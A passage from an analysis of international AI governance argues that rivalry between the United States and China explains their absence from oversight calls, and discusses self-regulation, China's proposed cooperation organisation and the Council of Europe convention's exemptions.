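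For AI, competition between states explains the most. The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, joined neither the September call nor the Paris Call. In September President Donald Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Rejeski saw a similar rivalry between states in nanotechnology. The evidence does not show whether the two countries stayed out because they feared falling behind or because they disliked regulation in general. China's absence need not mean that it rejects every international arrangement, since it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. The United States did sign the Council of Europe's convention, under a different president, but that treaty exempts defence and most research,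 where a country would least want to slow down.
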